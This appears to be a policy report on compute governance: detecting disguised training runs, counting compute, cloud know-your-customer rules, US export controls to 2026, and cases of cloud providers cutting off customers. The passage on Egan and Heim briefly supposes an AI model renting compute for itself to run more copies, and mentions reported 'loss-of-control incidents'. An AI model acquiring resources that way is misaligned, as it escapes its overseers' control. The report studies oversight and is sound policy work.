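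Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They collected nine basic readings, including power, temperature and memory use, every second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training.

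Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and improving the classifier. Some disguises slowed the chips down, some mixed training with inference, and some imitated cryptocurrency mining. To see how well the classifier detected unfamiliar disguises, they trained it on all but one disguise and tested it on the one left out. It caught at least 90% of the training in 15 of 20 groups of disguises. It did worst, at 43 to 87%, against an evader who had studied how an earlier version worked. One disguise of this kind ran four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second measurement periods, so that training filled less than half of each.

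Training is hard to hide because it needs more computation than inference on the same data. In training, the chips run the model forward to produce an answer, then work backward to calculate how to adjust it. The backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. A developer can spread this work out or hide it among other activity, but the training then takes longer and costs more. Heim and colleagues made a similar point about frontier training runs, which are so expensive that even a modest loss of efficiency could make disguising them unaffordable.

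The largest machines in Rahman and Tajdari's experiments had eight chips, whereas frontier clusters have tens of thousands. Disguised training was easier to catch on several chips than on one, because the chips have to exchange data. The method may therefore work even better on a big cluster, but nobody has shown this at frontier scale.

False alarms create a conflict of interest. With an error rate of 3%, a provider that checked 1,000 workloads that involved no training would wrongly flag about 30. Whoever runs the classifier can reduce false alarms by making it less sensitive. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept more false alarms to catch every training run, and a provider to prefer fewer to avoid bothering good customers. The NYSE had similar discretion over its surveillance of specialists, and it chose settings that ignored much of their misconduct. A regulator relying on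 providers' classifiers would need to set the sensitivity itself or at least inspect the settings.

### Counting compute

A provider can estimate how much compute a customer has used by multiplying four numbers:

compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization × time in seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. It is below 100% partly because chips sometimes wait for data.

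Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieves 40% utilization. Together the chips perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

Dividing 10²⁶ by this rate gives 2.5 million seconds, so the developer reaches the threshold in about 29 days.

A provider with only billing records knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, but has to guess the utilization. Assuming 100% gives an upper limit on the customer's compute, and the customer appears to reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. If utilization is actually 30%, the customer needs almost 39 days. Peak speed also depends on how precisely the chip represents numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists a peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for Nvidia's H100 with 8-bit numbers. The peak is about half that with 16-bit numbers, so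 a provider that does not know which format a customer used could be wrong by a factor of two.

If the developer instead splits the training run between two providers, renting 50,000 chips from each for the same 29 days, each provider counts 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is half the threshold, so neither sees the developer cross it.

The developer could also use all 100,000 chips at one provider for about two weeks and then move the partly trained model to another. Each provider would again count about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it would also see a rate of 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, fast enough to reach the threshold within a month. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to measure the rate as well as the total. Measuring the rate helps less when the developer uses both providers at once, because each sees only half of it.

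Heim and colleagues expected that splitting a training run across providers would be impractical if the threshold stayed just above the largest existing models. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. A developer that wanted to use 10²⁷ FLOP while staying below 10²⁶ at every provider would need more than ten providers with large clusters available, and few firms can supply compute on that scale.

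This defence weakens as training runs grow beyond the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer could split a run of that size among six providers and stay below a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold at each one. The largest known AI data centre has computing power equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. At the speed and utilization in the example above, it would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days.

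A customer's total also covers many separate jobs. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. If a provider added up all of OpenAI's computing, the total would soon pass 10²⁶ operations, but the provider would not know whether any single model had used that much. Compute counts are therefore most useful for finding large developers that regulators have not noticed. They are less useful for OpenAI and Anthropic, because regulators already know that these companies train very large models and need to know whether the models are safe.

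### Audits and shared records

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has ordinary business reasons to use several providers, which in 2026 were mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Even if OpenAI was hiding nothing, somebody would have to combine these firms' records to work out its total compute use.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose audits of the compute that cloud firms supply. Each firm would use the formula above to calculate every large customer's total and compare it with the chip-hours billed to that customer. It would report twice a year to an accredited auditor or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls on chips. The cloud firms would also share information through a common platform, much as financial institutions share signs of fraud. In the example with two providers, the platform could add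 the two halves and show that the developer had reached 10²⁶.

Adding up a developer's compute use across providers would require recognising the same customer behind different company names. Sharing those totals could also reveal the developer's plans to providers that compete with it, and Heim and colleagues noted that it might raise antitrust problems. An independent body could receive the records and keep them from rivals, but providers would still have to trust that body with sensitive customer information.

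Reports twice a year would arrive too late to stop most training. If the developer in the example started on 1 January, it would finish before the end of the month, but a report on the first half of the year might not arrive until July. Avellar and Grunewald instead wanted to check whether foreign cloud firms that buy American chips were respecting possible limits on how much compute they could sell to certain customers. A record after the fact may be enough for that.

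Even this system is still a proposal. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access to chips, and the accreditation scheme for auditors did not exist. BIS also had a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as moderately effective.

### What a provider cannot see

Developers test a model for dangerous capabilities by giving it questions or tasks and examining what it does. To a cloud provider's monitoring systems, these tests look like any other inference. The provider can see that chips are running, but not the questions, the model's answers or what the developer did about them. Its records could therefore look almost identical whether the developer tested the model carefully or skipped the tests.

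Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider cannot verify such details without access to the customer's code or data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reached a similar conclusion about agreements between countries. To check an evaluation result, someone has to establish which model, data and code the developer used and then examine them. Even if the test score is reliable, deciding whether the risk is acceptable takes a separate judgement about what the test measures.

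| Safety condition | What a provider can check | What needs other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer has disclosed its identity and owners | Company registers, identity documents and payment details | Owners hiding behind front companies |
| The developer has reported a large training run | Whether its use of compute fits the report | Its use of other providers and its own chips |
| The developer keeps its models secure | The data centre, hardware and network | The developer's staff, accounts and software |
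| The developer has not trained on prohibited data | Very little | The training data itself |
| The developer has tested for dangerous capabilities | Whether it has an evaluator's certificate | How thorough the tests were and what they found |
| The model's safeguards work | Whether it has an evaluator's certificate | Repeated attempts to get around the safeguards |

Providers could still enforce the last two conditions if an outside evaluator did the testing. The developer would have to show a certificate before renting a large cluster or offering the model to the public. Stock exchanges similarly rely on companies' independent auditors. Certificates would greatly reduce the provider's costs, but the system would be only as good as the evaluators.

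The provider would also need to know that the model running on its chips was the certified one. A developer could get a certificate for one version and run another. Heim and colleagues found that providers could not identify a particular model without looking at customers' code or data.

Some providers can partly work around this. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own services, so they can send test questions to those models as any user could. They would learn something about the safeguards on the versions they sell, but nothing about versions that Anthropic uses only internally.

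Confidential computing might eventually let a developer prove that a particular model took a particular test and got a particular score, without showing anyone the model. Some chips, including the H100, contain a protected area that hides code and data from the provider but can produce a signed statement about what ran there. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully tried out such methods in commercial use. An expert would still have to design the test, because even a verified score would be worthless if the test were too easy.

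### Checking firms that own their chips

A company that trains models in its own data centres has no independent provider to check it. Heim and colleagues argue that such a company should not escape the rules by calling its compute use internal. Because the company would gain from misreporting its own training, they suggest direct inspections, whistleblower protections, a register of chip sales and perhaps licences for large data centres.

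Inspectors can be fooled too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment that accuses three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators filled a facility with fake servers carrying real-looking labels and serial numbers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

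Owners could also falsify data from their chips. Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody can alter the readings, which is reasonable when a customer rents chips from a cloud firm but not when the company under inspection controls the machines. In the second case, their classifier would need chips that protect the readings from tampering and sign them before sending them to the inspector.

Another approach is to measure a chip's power draw from the outside. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports an experiment that used the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 to distinguish training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy.

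In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The operator declares what the chip will do, the inspector records the electrical current during that work, and a program flags anything that later looks different. On one H200 chip, it detected all 188 periods in which Kimpson had hidden training among inference, usually within a few seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every chip in a cluster of 100,000 produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get more than 11,000 an hour, so they would need to combine signals from many chips before acting.

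The method also depends on the initial recording containing only permitted work. Kimpson used 340 five-second samples of such work to set the alarm level. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training, 90 seconds in total, the program completely stopped detecting one form of hidden training and gave no warning. Kimpson used a very small model and did not test an operator that changes its disguises to evade the detector.

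Even perfect detection of undeclared work would leave declared work unchecked. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a way for an operator to prove that a cluster ran only declared work, but deliberately does not address whether that work complied with the rules. If a developer declares that it is training a frontier model, an inspector still has to find out whether the developer has tested the model.

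Some of these methods could be used much sooner than others. Ansari rates billing records as ready now, although a single provider's records miss compute that a developer owns or rents elsewhere. Meters built into chips to count operations still need research, and Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would take 18 months to four years to develop them. It would then take about four more years for enough of the new chips to enter use. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need no new technology. Their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and were willing to report it.

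### The growing share of compute for running models

Training thresholds ignore inference, which takes up much of a developer's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more of its compute for research and development than for inference in 2024, but that the two shares were about equal by 2025. Agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, are adding to the demand for inference. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

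Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a developer can also make a model more capable through extra inference, by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best one. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model used enough compute when answering. A rule based on training compute would miss that model, even if it was just as dangerous as one trained with more.

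Providers can measure inference compute with the same formula, and the total gives them a rough idea of how many copies of a model are running and how fast. Knowing the customer is harder for inference than for a training run, which has one large customer with a contract for months of capacity. A deployed model may receive millions of short requests, many from software that other companies have built on it, and the person who makes a harmful request may have no relationship with the provider. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude much more on privacy than measuring a training run.

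Ansari finds that major firms already use technology that could support 15 of 20 possible methods for overseeing inference. But none of the 20 would be adequate against a company or government that ran the model itself and had a state's resources. Cloud firms also have no control over people who download a model and run it on their own computers.

The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts and adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. The chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which is inference, and less time on the adjustment that follows. Some of the disguises that Rahman and Tajdari tested mixed training and inference in a similar way, and their early classifiers did little better than chance against them. Later versions caught at least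 87%. A rule based on total compute would not require providers to distinguish training from inference, but it would also cover companies that train nothing and only run a popular model for millions of users.

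## Customer checks that governments have asked of cloud firms, 2021 to 2026

Governments have mostly asked cloud firms to find out who is renting their machines, which is simpler than measuring training runs. The idea comes from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a bank to verify who a customer is, work out who controls it and look for suspicious conduct. From 2021 to 2026, US officials and California legislators drafted several such rules for compute providers, but most never took effect.

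### From hackers to AI developers

President Trump signed the first of these measures, Executive Order 13984, on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. It dealt with foreign hackers who rented American servers and had nothing to do with AI. The hackers often rented through resellers and had usually dropped the accounts by the time investigators arrived. The order required the Commerce Department to write rules making US cloud firms verify foreign customers' identities and keep records of their contact details, payment methods and internet addresses. It also allowed Commerce to ban or restrict accounts held by particular foreigners, or by customers in countries that hackers often used. The department took public comments that autumn but did not publish a draft rule until 2024.

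Microsoft proposed similar checks for AI in 2023. Its policy paper, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, called for licences for developers of highly capable models and for the data centres that ran them. It also recommended that cloud firms identify the customers using their most powerful services.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government set a compute threshold above which cloud providers would have to identify the customer, keep records and look for fraud. At the time, US cloud firms had no duty to verify who a customer was before renting out advanced AI chips. Providers would also report customers who matched a high-risk profile supplied by the government, and the government could order providers to refuse some of those customers. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and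 revise the threshold as training became more efficient.

Much of Egan and Heim's argument was about China. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still use the same chips through the cloud. They opposed a complete ban on this access because it would take business from American cloud firms and push Chinese companies to find compute elsewhere. They also saw an advantage in renting chips rather than exporting them, because a cloud firm can see how much compute a customer is using and stop the service at any time, while a government cannot recall a chip after export.

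Egan and Heim also saw domestic uses for KYC records. The records would show officials which American companies were working at the frontier and help them check whether those companies kept their voluntary safety promises. If a later law put safety duties on models above a certain size, the cloud firm could serve as a checkpoint. Egan and Heim called this "the groundwork for domestic safety regulations" but did not propose the regulations themselves.

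In a footnote, they considered an AI model that tries to rent compute for itself, for example to run more copies. An identity check would at least require a real person or company behind the account. This scenario looked remote in 2023, but by December 2026 Microsoft was citing recent "loss-of-control incidents" among its reasons for wanting new rules.

### The January 2024 proposal

Biden's Executive Order 14110 added AI to the unfinished work on hackers. The Commerce Department then published one proposed rule to carry out both orders, in January 2024. It would have required US cloud firms to:

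- verify the identity of every foreign customer and of its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it
- make sure that foreign companies reselling their services did the same
- certify each year that their checks were up to date
- report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model capable of helping hackers

The report on a training run would have covered the run's size and dates, and the customer's measures to protect the finished model from theft. Commerce would also have gained the power, promised in the 2021 order, to ban or restrict foreign accounts.

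Cloud companies and their trade associations objected on several grounds. A firm cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so a rule about foreigners would also have ended anonymous sign-up for Americans. The definition of a cloud service also covered small companies that rent out ordinary web servers for a few dollars a month. Foreign customers could avoid the checks by choosing a foreign provider. Cloud firms said about the AI reports that they could not know what a customer was training without looking at data they had promised not to inspect.

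Most of these objections apply only weakly to frontier compute. Nobody rents tens of thousands of chips anonymously, and a provider that spends months negotiating a contract already knows who the customer is. Commerce had written a rule aimed at hackers, who need very little computing power, and added AI to it. A rule that started at a high compute threshold, as Egan and Heim had suggested, would have exempted the small hosting companies and almost all of their customers.

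The rule was still a proposal in January 2025, when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the AI reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the Commerce Department could still require the identity checks, but it appears never to have finalised the rule.

Executive Order 14110 also covered American companies. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from cluster owners and frontier developers. Developers would have had to describe their safety tests, but their access to chips would not have depended on the results. The proposal went no further after the order was revoked.

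### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed a bill in August 2024 that put duties on cloud firms whatever the nationality of their customers. SB 1047 applied to operators of clusters that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 50,000 Nvidia H100s working with 8-bit numbers. Whenever a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

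- record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- repeat these checks before each further use on that scale
- keep the records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models

The last duty is unusual because SB 1047 would have required a cloud firm to build the technical means to stop a frontier developer, but did not say when to use them.

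Developers had separate duties, which the attorney general would have enforced in court. They had to write and follow a safety protocol, and they could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An operator could therefore have rented a whole cluster to a developer with no safety protocol and still complied with its own part of the law, as long as it had recorded the developer's details.

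An operator that skipped the checks faced a fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a cluster of 50,000 earns $100,000 an hour. Fines of that size would hardly have deterred a hyperscaler, although a public case brought by the attorney general might have.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main complaint was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and might miss smaller ones used in riskier settings, so the veto was not a judgment on the customer checks. But California's narrower 2025 law on frontier developers, SB 53, left out the duties on cluster operators.

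### The chip rule of January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration published a rule that would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere. The rule gave close allies generous exemptions and most other countries a quota. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) gives the quota as 790 million points of total processing performance per country from 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. A country could get up to twice as much if its government promised to protect the chips in line with US security interests. Cloud firms could get approval to build data centres abroad, with limits on where they put their computing power.

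This rule came closer than the others to making access to large clusters conditional on good conduct. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a note for trade lawyers, described its purpose as giving access to companies and countries that accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". In practice these were mainly precautions against theft and smuggling, such as guarded buildings, protected networks and reports on the chips' location. A company could meet them all without testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

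Chip makers and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies then spent a year and a half unsure which parts still applied, because the rule remained in the regulations until November 2026.

KYC checks returned in a different form in January 2026, when a rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China. One condition was that the buyer run "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely, which left the US government relying on Chinese buyers to screen their own customers.

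### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until late 2026, US export law barely restricted cloud services. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, advised in 2009 that its rules did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014 (law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A data centre in a third country could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that could not legally import them. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, did this in Norway, renting chips from the British neocloud Nscale through a Singaporean subsidiary that provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025 (Morales, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, 2026).

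BIS filed a rule to restrict such arrangements on 16 November 2026. As an interim final rule, it took effect on 19 November, while the agency was still collecting comments. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang. According to the announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

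The rule concerns companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The most important of these countries is China. The text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence in three situations:

1. A company ships controlled chips to a data centre and knows that the data centre will supply a significant volume of compute to such a customer.
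2. A data centre abroad already has the chips and later starts supplying that much compute to such a customer. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the change needs the licence.
3. A data centre was already supplying it before the rule came out and wants to continue.

BIS will decide applications case by case. It expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including whether they have any indirect Chinese ownership. Export law treats awareness that something is very likely as knowledge, so a company cannot protect itself by not asking.

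The rule requires a licence to ship chips abroad, or to change their use once they are there, when a data centre will serve a restricted customer. It does not treat remote access itself as an export, although some summaries, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), described it that way. A Chinese company can therefore still legally build a data centre on American soil and use it from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*.

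### How many chips the limit allows

A "significant volume" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, in one data centre or across several that operate as a linked whole. BIS uses this score to compare chips with different designs. For a single chip,

score = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits in each number.

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so its score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The limit is therefore

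12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

The score is the same for 16-bit numbers because the chip processes them more slowly but each number is longer, so officials do not need to know which format the customer uses. The newer B200 scores about 36,000. The main threshold for export controls on a single chip is a score of 4,800, according to Mondaq, which republishes law firms' notes.

| Chip | Score | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
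| --- | --- | --- |
| A chip at the main control limit | 4,800 | 2,500 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 |

ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway would score about 72 million, six times the limit. The limit, equivalent to about 758 H100s, is small by frontier standards. At 40% utilization, that many H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI was using over two thousand times as many by the end of 2025. BIS evidently wanted to keep Chinese companies away from medium-sized clusters as well as from frontier training runs.

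A Chinese company could stay below the limit at each of ten unconnected data centres and still use about 7,500 H100s in total. This setup would be poorly suited to training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but it could work well for inference. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the machines serving Chinese customers from the rest.

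The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show someone. ByteDance runs some of the largest in the world. To use the exemption, a data centre operator has to know that a customer is using the chips to recommend videos and not to train a language model. Identity documents don't show this, so the operator would have to rely on what the customer says or use some of the workload monitoring that Heim and colleagues proposed.

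The main deadlines are close together:

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Last day to complete qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving restricted customers need a licence to continue |

A data centre that misses the February deadline may "face future export restrictions", which could be a heavier penalty than a fine for a neocloud that has to keep buying new chips. Morrison Foerster expects disputes over earlier rentals to Chinese companies, because BIS also made contestable claims about whether those rentals were legal.

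The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. American companies with data centres in those countries are exempt if the chip exporter files reports. The exemption gives US hyperscalers an advantage over local competitors.

### Nvidia checks its customers' customers

Nvidia began pressuring neoclouds before BIS acted. Downing (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that overseas cloud partners faced a 51% non-Chinese quota. Nvidia has also reportedly demanded neoclouds' customer lists. After BIS released the rule, Nvidia warned buyers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

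Nvidia also plans to make neoclouds outside the United States verify where their chips are. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the company has given no start date and that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. At that accuracy, it can detect that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China, but it can't show who is using a chip in Malaysia.

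These are private checks made under legal pressure. Nvidia can insist on them because a neocloud that refuses may not get its next shipment. This is what Kraakman's theory predicts, since the largest supplier started asking questions once suppliers faced possible penalties for what their customers did. Officials did not have to inspect every neocloud. But Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the answers, because a list of who rents how many chips would be useful to its sales staff.

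The checks also affected companies that may have done nothing wrong. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean newspaper's report that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop all shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Banks reportedly suspended loans for data centres there. Using figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, AIAIAI.FYI estimates that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule. A supplier that fears prosecution has good reason to avoid a whole region, because it bears little of the harm from turning away innocent customers.

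None of Nvidia's reported demands concerns how a neocloud's customers test their models.

### Microsoft's case for more regulation

In December 2026, Microsoft made much larger proposals than the customer checks it had favoured in 2023. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) describes AI development as a race "being run without rules" and rejects the idea that developers can be left to manage the risks alone. It proposes legally mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

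For frontier-scale compute, Microsoft wants providers to establish:

- who is obtaining it
- who ultimately controls that access
- whether the customer's later activity suggests a stolen account, an attempt to evade the rules or serious misuse

The same checks would apply to customers with special access to a model's most dangerous capabilities. Microsoft also wants countries to agree on common minimum standards, including when a provider must look more closely at a customer and what records it must keep. Otherwise a customer refused in one country could sign up in another.

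Microsoft proposes passing laws now that would let governments step in later if an AI capability became too dangerous for private companies to control. Governments would start by demanding information, tests and safeguards. If these were not enough, they could restrict access to resources "such as computing power". A provider might then have to refuse a developer on safety grounds, but the government would make that decision.

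Microsoft plausibly has commercial reasons to favour such rules. It already has large compliance departments, and the cost of customer checks does not rise in proportion to sales. If the checks cost $10 million a year, they would take 5% of the revenue of a neocloud with $200 million in sales, but only 0.01% for a cloud business with $100 billion. Common rules would also stop a less careful competitor from winning customers that Microsoft turned away. If the government decides who may have compute, Microsoft does not have to explain a refusal to an important customer. Mandatory tests would fall heavily on independent developers whose models compete with Microsoft's.

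The safety reading is also reasonable. If one provider cannot keep a strict condition while its rivals remain lax, it is sensible for it to ask for a law. The NYSE was in that position when General Motors threatened to leave. The law would also burden Microsoft, which would have to monitor profitable customers and might lose their business if a government restricted them. The details Microsoft supports should help distinguish the two readings. A company mainly interested in safety should accept a high threshold that spares small providers, and should want inspectors to check its own use of compute as well as its customers'. If Microsoft lobbies for a low threshold and an exemption for in-house training, the commercial reading will look much stronger.

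### Identity, nationality and safety

No US measure from 2021 to 2026 made a domestic developer's access to compute depend on its safety practices. Some measures required American companies to report, and one would have required cloud firms to identify those companies. The rules that denied access to compute were based on where a company or data centre was, who owned it or how well it guarded its chips.

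| Measure | Customers affected | What access to compute depended on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 order and January 2024 proposal | Foreign customers of US cloud firms | Verified identity, and not being on a list of banned users |
| September 2024 proposal | US developers and cluster owners | Nothing, because they only had to report |
| SB 1047 | Anyone renting enough compute to train a covered model | Identity, payment details and stated purpose |
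| January 2025 chip rule | Buyers and data centres abroad | Country, ownership and security against theft |
| November 2026 rule | Companies with headquarters or a parent in China and other embargoed countries | Nationality, amount of compute and, for recommender systems, type of use |

Real safety conditions appear only in proposals. Microsoft's 2023 blueprint would have required developers of the most capable models to hold licences. Egan and Heim mention that Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, suggested that the United States limit sales of its best chips to buyers who accept minimum standards. Microsoft's 2026 paper proposes keeping restrictions on compute in reserve.

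Identity rules have been easier to write than safety rules because a provider can apply them without judging anyone's research. Ownership records, for example, usually show whether a company has a Chinese parent. Providers could also apply a safety rule if a public agency gave them an equally clear answer, such as a list of developers whose models had passed the required tests. No US agency publishes such a list, but if one did, providers could check it before handing over a large cluster, much as banks check sanctions lists.

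## When cloud firms have cut customers off: Parler and an Israeli military unit

Without a government list of unsafe developers, a compute provider that wants to refuse service to one has to rely on its own contract. Two hyperscalers have enforced their terms against well-known customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, and Microsoft stopped providing some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit in September 2025. Neither customer was training frontier models, but a provider cutting off an AI developer would face many of the same problems.

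### Seven weeks of warnings and 31 hours' notice

Parler started in 2018 as a conservative alternative to Twitter. It removed as few posts as possible and relied on juries of users to judge the ones that people reported. That June it accepted AWS's standard customer agreement. Amazon Web Services' *Opposition to Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2021) and the court's later ruling quote the clauses that mattered:

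- Parler had to make sure that its users' posts complied with AWS's acceptable-use policy, which banned illegal, harmful or "otherwise objectionable" content.
- AWS could suspend service immediately upon notice if Parler broke the agreement or endangered the security of others.
- Either side could end the contract if the other had not fixed a serious breach within 30 days of being told about it.
- AWS could also end the contract immediately whenever it had the right to suspend service.

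AWS's right to leave immediately made the 30-day period almost worthless to Parler.

On 17 November 2020, AWS sent Parler two examples of threatening posts and asked how it dealt with them. In the same email, AWS called Parler's recent growth "exciting", according to GeekWire. AWS sent more than 100 further examples over the next seven weeks, including calls to assassinate politicians and shoot police officers. AWS says Parler was slow to remove them and sometimes needed several reminders.

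Parler (2021) told the court that it had removed such posts promptly, that AWS had never called its methods inadequate, and that AWS was still trying to sell it more software in mid-December. According to Parler's *Complaint* (2021), AWS told the company on 7 January, the day after the riot at the US Capitol, to consider the latest complaint "resolved".

Two days later AWS decided to suspend the service. By then Parler had a backlog of 26,000 reported posts. It planned to have volunteers clear them, but AWS did not think that would work. Parler received the notice at 5:19 p.m. on 9 January, and AWS set the cut-off for 11:59 p.m. the next day, just under 31 hours later. Parler says it had removed all but about 1,000 of the posts by the time it went offline.

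Outside pressure probably affected the timing. The trade publication DCD reported that members of the public had complained to AWS about Parler for months and that AWS had rebuffed them. AWS announced the suspension after wider press coverage and after Google and Apple had removed Parler from their app stores. AWS said in its *Response to Congress Letter re Parler Suspension* (2021) that it had followed its usual review process and had not contacted Apple or Google. It had been sending Parler warnings since November, but little in their dealings before the riot suggested that AWS was about to cut Parler off.

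### The court ruling and Parler's return

Parler sued on 11 January and asked a federal court to make AWS restore the service. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused ten days later. Her *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2021) noted that Parler had not denied hosting posts that broke AWS's policy. AWS could therefore suspend or end the service immediately, without first giving Parler 30 days to fix the breach.

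Parler also argued that AWS had conspired to protect Twitter, which had just signed a contract with AWS. Rothstein called the evidence for this "dwindlingly slight". She added that AWS was not yet hosting Twitter's main feed and so could not have suspended it for similar posts. She also rejected the idea that the public interest favoured making AWS host incitement to violence.

The ruling was preliminary, made before either side could demand the other's documents, and Rothstein did not dismiss Parler's claims. But it came too late to keep Parler online and did not restore its access to AWS. MyNorthwest reported that Parler's second lawsuit, filed in a state court in March, asked for money instead of restored service.

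Parler's chief executive had predicted less than 12 hours of downtime because the company had avoided Amazon's proprietary technology. In its March complaint, Parler said instead that it had written its software to work with AWS and that moving it required extensive work. Other companies' reluctance to host Parler may have been the main obstacle. Parler said it had approached six other providers before it put up a basic website through a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021).

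Parler returned in mid-February, about five weeks after AWS stopped hosting it, on SkySilk, a small hosting company near Los Angeles. WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host* describes a slow site that did not yet accept new users. Parler had resisted stricter moderation for years, but it had now changed its rules and promised to use software and human moderators to remove incitement to violence. Losing AWS was not the only reason for the change, because Parler also wanted to get back into Apple's and Google's app stores.

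### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is an Israeli military intelligence unit that does roughly the same work as the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025, the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language news site Local Call reported that the unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

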